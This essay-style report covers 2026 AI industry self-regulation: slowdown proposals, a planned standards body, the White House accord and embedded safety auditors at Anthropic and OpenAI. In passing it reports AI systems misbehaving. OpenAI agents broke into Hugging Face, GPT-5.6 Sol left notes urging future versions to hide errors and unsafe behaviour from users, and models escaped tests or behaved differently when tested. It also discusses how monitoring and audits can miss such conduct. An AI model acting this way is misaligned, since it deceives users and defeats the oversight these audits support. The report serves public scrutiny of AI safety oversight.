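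The same passage suggests a commercial motive, because stolen weights would help Anthropic's competitors. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Holding back Mythos for four months was probably a larger sacrifice. Amodei said it gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

### Amodei's proposal and its reception

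Amodei had already argued in September for slowing down. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when others first called for one, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of agents could do. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, and argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

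The plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support to be legal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

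*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause in training "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It asks instead for legislation, including limits on how quickly AI can build its own successors.

Evaluators can assure a company that its rival has slowed down. This could be enough if the companies are in the second version of the game. In the first version, each would still gain by continuing, and evaluators would be useful mainly for showing who deserved a penalty.

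Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears* reported that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the essay, and that Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Altman had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff. But these statements are weak evidence of which game the companies are in. A joint pause is better than a joint race in both games, so an executive would call for one either way. The games differ in what a company does once it is confident that its rivals have stopped.

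No one has yet run that test properly. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which then had the lead, respond by releasing no new top models until the end of the year unless someone caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. These decisions are consistent with both versions of the game. A company in the second version would also have continued, because OpenAI had withdrawn one model without stopping development of others, and its rivals had no reliable way to see what it was training.

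Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases reduces misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

Others objected to who was making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and questions whether the industry should police itself. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had proposed no check on the officials who would enforce a speed limit, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. Le Pogam distrusts regulators as well as companies,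 but both critics' objections are reasons to have someone independent verify a slowdown.

Governments were much less enthusiastic about a slowdown than the companies were in September. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins," and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a few weeks fits easily within that lead, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research could use up all of it.

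## Whether market leaders set the norms for everyone else

A company that can't persuade its rivals to slow down may still influence them by example. When Anthropic wrote its safety framework in 2023, it hoped to start a "race to the top," in which developers compete to strengthen their safeguards. It also hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or shape new laws. If that happened, people would benefit from the most careful company's rules even when they used another company's model.

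### How a practice could spread

The argument is that a leading company adopts a practice, its rivals copy it, customers and insurers come to expect it, and lawmakers eventually require it.

Safety frameworks are the best example of market leaders setting norms for other companies. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's by March 2026 and say many had used it as a model.

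Besides Anthropic's example, the Seoul deadline probably prompted several companies to publish their frameworks. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one, but a year after the deadline Williams and Freund counted only 12 companies that had, including Anthropic. By that count, at least four of the 16 had no comparable framework.

The evidence on other practices is weaker. Anthropic says some companies have built bioweapon classifiers similar to its own, but it doesn't name them or show that they copied it. Companies worried about the same danger could have reached the same solution independently. A clearer case is OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, which followed a promise by Anthropic to do the same.

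The step involving customers and insurers has the least support. In principle, a bank could refuse to buy from a developer without a safety framework, or an insurer could charge that developer more. But customers gain little from safeguards that stop a stranger from making a weapon. They have much more reason to care whether the model is reliable and keeps their data private, so market pressure probably favors those qualities over protection against catastrophe.

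California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish safety frameworks. Williams and Freund describe companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these rules.

However, Anthropic committed in 2023 both to publish a framework and to pause if its safeguards were not ready. A framework takes little work to write and loses a company no customers, so it spreads more easily than a safeguard that delays a product.

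### Bad examples, and companies that ignore good ones

Other companies may also follow a market leader that weakens its safety commitments. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic had at least added risk reports and a public list of safety goals in return, and its rivals might not do the same.

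Reviewers for the AI Safety Index later criticized several leading companies for weakening their pledges, but OpenAI cited its own framework when it slowed work on Astra in August. Neither shows what effect Anthropic had, because competition already gave companies a reason to loosen their promises, and OpenAI slowed down just after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Good practice could also spread through Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar. Williams and Freund want other companies to promise the same. If those companies did, one company's improvement could spread to all of them, provided the others could see it and afford it. But if every company waits for a rival to pay for an expensive safeguard first, none of them will adopt it, even if they all keep their promises.

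Some companies may also gain by ignoring a norm, because they attract the customers that others refuse. In the chikungunya case, for instance, when Claude refused prompts, the reseller sent them to a more permissive competitor.

The records of xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek suggest that companies sign pledges more readily than they change what they do. xAI has published a safety framework. Its owner, Elon Musk, also signed a safety accord with President Trump in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But in the Grok case the previous winter, xAI tightened its rules only after governments and Apple pressured it. Safety frameworks mostly cover catastrophic dangers, not this kind of abuse, but the case suggests that having one did not make xAI careful in general.

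Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris call but came last in the AI Safety Index, with an F. DeepSeek, which also got an F, signed none of the three agreements. Both companies release open-weight models, which rules out some of the leaders' practices but doesn't prevent a company from testing its models or publishing the results.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries tried to regulate themselves long before AI companies did. In the United States, the share of people with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The worst of several accidents, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between companies, so careful ones suffered for the failures of others. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes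 emerged only in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices that companies had to follow, but did not set the results they had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much, and using less paper in its offices could count. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a persistent violator, but in the program's first decade it expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

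King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used emissions that companies had reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others in the same line of business that year:

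relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

A plant with a positive score polluted more than its peers. King and Lenox averaged each company's plant scores, giving larger plants more weight, and counted a fall in the average as an improvement.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. In two of the statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for unmeasured, lasting differences between companies. But with this stricter method, they estimated the difference only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. Membership among the companies in the study grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

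King and Lenox therefore advise caution about concluding that the program made its members worse, but they are more confident that it did not make members improve faster. Another weakness of the data is that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but the program's members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the leaders' code influenced the rest of the industry but had little effect on the companies that adopted it.

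Joining the industry's shared code made a heavy polluter look more like other companies, which improved its reputation even if it changed nothing, and gave it some protection from blame after an accident. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also discusses free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's good name and leaves others to do the work. AI companies could use safety frameworks in the same way, since a customer comparing two long frameworks can't easily tell which company follows its own.

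The chemical industry later made the program stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the program. So a weak scheme can improve, but this one took more than a decade and needed public data showing that it was not working.

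### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

US nuclear power companies had a more successful scheme, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). King and Lenox report that the scholar Joseph Rees studied INPO in 1994 and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. They did not test this themselves, so the comparison depends on Rees's judgment and not on matching data from the two industries.

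INPO could call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency with the power to close a plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment at an industry meeting.

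Rees also noted that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and that government regulation reduced competition between them. A nuclear operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose its customers to a careless rival.

### How AI compares

These two cases suggest that self-regulation works best when an industry has few companies, outsiders can see what each one does, the companies share a reputation, and someone can punish those that cheat.

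The number of AI companies is fairly favorable to industry norms, since only a handful build the strongest models, whereas the chemical association had about 180 members. In a small group, one company may benefit enough from the industry's reputation to contribute more than its share to protecting it. But open-weight models have been only months behind the leading models, so more developers soon have the same capabilities. A norm about a particular danger has to hold across this growing group, which includes companies in countries with different laws.

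Outsiders can see much less of AI companies' conduct than King and Lenox could see of chemical plants. Their study was possible only because American plants had to report their emissions, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public data show how often each AI developer's models break out of a test or how many dangerous requests get past its filters. OpenAI and Anthropic have published incidents they found in their own records, but a company that searches less thoroughly will find fewer incidents and may look safer.

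AI companies share a reputation, which gives them a reason to act together, though not necessarily to make AI safer. OpenAI announced its work with Anthropic and Google on common standards in September 2026, after a summer of incidents and public warnings from researchers had raised fears about the whole industry. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, but a polluting company suffers mainly through its reputation, which its trade association can also protect through public relations. AI developers fall between the two, because a rogue agent can damage its developer's own systems, as happened at OpenAI, while a weapon made with a model's help would mostly hurt other people.

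Punishment is the weakest point. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could force Anthropic to withdraw a model, but it acted suddenly and without a published standard, so a developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard can't tell whether skipping it would lead to a similar order. The NRC, by contrast, could start with an assessment from an industry body that knew the nuclear plants, then do its own inspection.

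King argues that effective programs rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. That threat is not strong in Washington, where President Trump has called warnings about AI "hoaxes" (Taha, *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could still act against companies that break their own public promises.

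AI companies also compete fiercely, unlike the nuclear operators. Overall, their position is closer to that of the chemical companies in 1989, with an even stronger incentive to cut corners. Without outside enforcement, common standards would probably be widely adopted on paper but lead to little extra improvement among members, as happened with Responsible Care.

### The proposal for an industry standards body

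In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would set and test common standards. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms and is funded by them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scores above certain thresholds as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover skills such as hacking and biology, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

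Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States, whether open or closed and wherever it came from. The body could also coordinate a slowdown, giving each company more confidence that its rivals would pause too.

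However, the main check in Hassabis's proposal comes shortly before release, so it would not have covered the unreleased research model that helped break into Hugging Face. The proposal would encourage good internal security and safety research, but would not require developers to submit a model for testing before using it internally.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air travel, and that the new agency could block a release from its first day. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear timetable for making them mandatory.

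Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, questions whether FINRA is a good model. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of millions of dollars than to follow the rules properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted," but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. This suggests that government supervision alone doesn't make an industry-funded body strict. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, also draws on financial history and concludes that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

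#### What became of the proposal

The idea quickly gained support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end," according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

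The Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The proposal was partly a response to companies' complaints about the government's improvised restrictions in June.

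The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It was to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).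 The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government role | SEC must approve its rules | Federal oversight | No oversight |
| Who takes part | US brokerage firms | Frontier developers, at first voluntarily | Undecided |
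| Strongest penalty | Fines and expulsion | Keeping a model off the US market | None announced |

SAFA was to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the planners thought it lacked the resources to do enough.

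These tasks would make AI companies' conduct easier to see, which is one of the conditions they currently fail to meet. Common rules for reporting incidents would be especially useful because they would let outsiders compare companies, which now each decide what to disclose. But removing government oversight, which made the plan easier to launch, also means that SAFA would not have a regulator behind it, as INPO did and depended on.

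A US body would also have limited reach abroad. Kahn points out that a foreign government developing a model for its own military would not care about access to the American market. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) argues for an international standards body modeled on those in global finance. Trager considers this realistic in the near term, unlike a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI development.

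### Rules that only the leaders can afford

Smaller companies suspect that the leaders want rules that would keep others out. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to Taha, Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but questions who should write them, who can take part and whom they would protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which is consistent with this position.

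The charge is plausible because many safety costs don't shrink with the size of the company. Suppose testing, auditing and security for a frontier model cost $50 million a year, an invented figure. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, an annual rate of nearly $27 billion, so it would spend about 0.2% of its revenue. A company with annual revenue of $200 million would spend 25%. The leaders could sincerely believe the rules were necessary and still benefit from them.

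Hassabis's proposal exempts any model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and reserves places on the proposed body's board for independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. Most small companies would therefore have no new costs. But a small company would lose the exemption when its model catches up with the leaders', just as it becomes a serious competitor. The body could reduce this problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and paying for the tests itself.

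Under the September plan, SAFA itself would decide which models to assess. Its planners did not expect Meta or many open-model developers to be in the first round, although those companies could come under its standards later. They would avoid the immediate cost, but the first rules could reflect how three companies with hosted models work. Some people in the industry worried that open-model developers would struggle to take part in writing the rules.

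Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which offers some protection against a cartel but also makes self-regulation harder to enforce. It is partly why the chemical association had little power to punish its members. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* reports that even a body set up by the AI industry alone would need legislation, in part to avoid accusations of collusion. FINRA has that legal basis, since federal law authorized its creation and the SEC must approve its rules. Without similar backing, three leading AI companies that punished a smaller rival for breaking their standards could be accused of the conduct that Gomez describes.

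## The 2026 White House accord and outside auditors

While Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were still planning their standards body, they and three other companies promised at the White House to let outsiders check their safety controls. President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir also attended, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, but did not sign.

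### What the six companies signed

The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, in which each company agrees to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
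3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The controls have to cover training as well as public use, unlike the main check in Hassabis's proposal. They would therefore have applied to the research model that helped break into Hugging Face.

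The accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it also names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to work on standards. Asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." The signatories did accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

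The auditor also assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what it intends. If a company plans to review its agents' activity once a week, an auditor could truthfully report that it does so, even if a weekly review could come too late to stop an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and finished their work there within three days. To be useful, an auditor also has to judge whether the controls are good enough, and the accord contains no standard for that beyond the word "robust." The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord does not promise the public a copy.

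### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement quoted in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Musk's SpaceX took part in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce its controls |
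| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

These deadlines make the accord easier to check. As with the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, outsiders will be able to see in January which companies have announced an auditor. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines also means that a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and each company will write its own standards.

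### Flexible oversight or self-policing

Londono makes the best case for the accord in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono argues that companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes, and that auditors may find a flaw before it hurts anyone. Companies can also choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, audit records would help a court decide whether the company was reckless or had followed the best practices of the time. Londono also sees the Federal Trade Commission as a possible enforcer.

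Londono still has serious doubts. A new developer that never signed would face no obvious consequence for ignoring the accord, and small companies had no part in writing rules that may later apply to them. No agency is responsible for deciding whether a company's controls are "robust." Companies don't know whether a good audit result would protect them from legal action, or whether a bad one could bring export controls like those the government imposed on Anthropic's models in June. This uncertainty weakens the argument for flexibility, since a company has less reason to pay for a thorough audit if it can't predict how the government will respond to the result.

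Critics of the accord objected to relying on the companies at all. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster." David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wanted binding law instead. Representative Yvette Clarke, also a Democrat, expected "more promises made and broken in secret."

The critics are right that nothing in the accord compels a company to keep its word. But the promise of an outside auditor goes further than most earlier pledges, which left companies largely to judge themselves. National Law Review compares it to audits in finance and health care, where managers are not the only people who decide whether their controls work. It also points out that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete. The accord's value therefore depends largely on the quality of the audits. Londono sees companies' freedom to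 choose their own auditors as an advantage, but that freedom also gives them the easiest way to make an audit worthless.

### What makes an audit worth having

An audit should reassure people only if the auditor would probably have found any serious problem and told them about it. That depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see and publish, and what happens after a bad report.

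A company that hires its own auditor can replace one that finds too much. An auditor who wants to be hired again can please the client without lying, by agreeing to examine a narrower question. Funding from donors, or from a pool that all developers pay into, would reduce this pressure. Having someone other than the company assign the auditor would help even more.

Access matters because the most important evidence may be rare. Suppose 1% of a developer's test runs contain serious misbehavior. An auditor who reads 300 runs chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

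chance of seeing a case = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the company chooses the 300 runs, the calculation no longer holds. Random sampling also works badly for very rare events. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models found three in about 141,000 test runs. An auditor who read 30,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 50% chance of finding at least one. An auditor needs to search the full records or talk to employees who know where to look to catch problems like these.

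The right to publish is harder to settle because companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A full description of a weakness in a filter, for example, could help attackers. But a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the details a company most wants to protect can also be evidence of danger, in a report NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A reasonable compromise would let the company remove secrets but not conclusions, and let the auditor say where something is missing and how much it matters. Any delay in publication should have a fixed end.

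Finally, an audit report that finds problems has to lead to changes. Under the accord, the board committee must see that the company fixes any problems, but there is no deadline, and the auditor has nobody else to turn to if the committee does nothing. The pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew in February would have required a specific action in response to certain findings. Without such a requirement, pressure to act has to come from customers, journalists, lawmakers and regulators, who can respond to a report only if they see it.

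### METR's team inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its most generous arrangement two weeks after signing the accord. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

NDTV reports that the six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture may limit their work, because a model's design can affect how easily people monitor its reasoning. Still, the team can look for problems that Anthropic did not ask it to investigate, which an evaluator hired to run one test cannot do.

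The publication terms are strong too. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted information. But earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

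Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at this level, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Afterward, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to displease the company.

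Anthropic chose all these evaluators itself. It says they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR seems well placed to meet this condition, since it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That should make it easier for METR to refuse unacceptable terms, provided its donors don't have a stake in the result.

Accenture, a consulting firm, is a more doubtful choice. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on one AI developer, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. It may therefore be good at finding faults that would worry those customers, but less willing to conclude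 that a powerful model should not be sold. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The access is similar, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the regulator can punish the bank if the examiners find something wrong. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and its main power is to tell the public what it finds.

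Employee-like access also creates a security risk, since anyone who breaks into an evaluator's systems may find an AI company's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for publicly available models in one and probed METR's public-facing systems in the other. METR believes they got no sensitive information. These incidents support Anthropic's decision to have the team use company computers, but they don't justify withholding evidence that evaluators could safely examine on Anthropic's premises.

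### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September, Altman had promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access." On November 16, the company announced its first agreements, with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
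- **METR** will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its own models.
- **Goodfire** will analyze the inner workings of models during training. It will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI had already found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo and OpenAI had also found in earlier work that models may behave differently in tests. A company that relies on its own tests could miss both problems, so it makes sense for Transluce to examine the tests themselves.

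The assessments are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than four months, so it may replace some of the models Apollo studies before Apollo finishes its reports.

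OpenAI also controls more of what the assessors can see than Anthropic does with METR. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it can investigate | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about specific models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged documents, model architecture | Material that is impractical to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
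| What it can publish | Its findings, without a company veto | Its conclusions in two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| What the company can redact | Narrowly defined information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |

Apollo has some useful protections. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data or request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain in public how a redaction affects its conclusions, and it will list the questions it could not assess. But if OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, readers have to trust Apollo's judgment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay may be necessary while the company fixes a security flaw, but a long one would be more harmful than in most industries because people could be using the model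 the whole time.

The rules on talking to employees are the most restrictive. OpenAI decides which employees may speak to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report.

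Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so in its report and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the reports, but the request for confirmation could show managers that someone had talked.

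Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

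In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise. This seems right. The assessors will see training data, source code and unreleased models, much more than customers can see, but few employees work under the restrictions placed on the assessors. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord was an easier standard to meet because it requires only an independent assessment. Other signatories could use it in the same way.

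### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see problems that an auditor would take months to find, but they depend on the company for their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." It said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

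The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

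The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers may have broken a legitimate rule while doing useful work, since evaluators often need the information a company most wants to protect. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the alleged breach and chose the punishment, so outsiders have no independent finding. Even if the firings were justified, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

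OpenAI's list of approved employees could help a little, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk. It does less for an employee who has noticed something wrong but is not on the list. An employee can also resign and speak publicly, as an Anthropic researcher did in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But resigning cuts off the employee's access to new evidence and leaves the company with one fewer internal critic.

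After the firings, Korbak said that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had the same access as employees, and called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise." METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would let employees raise concerns without first telling their managers. The board committees that are supposed to meet by the end of January could also protect employees by reviewing the dismissal of anyone who had been working with an auditor.

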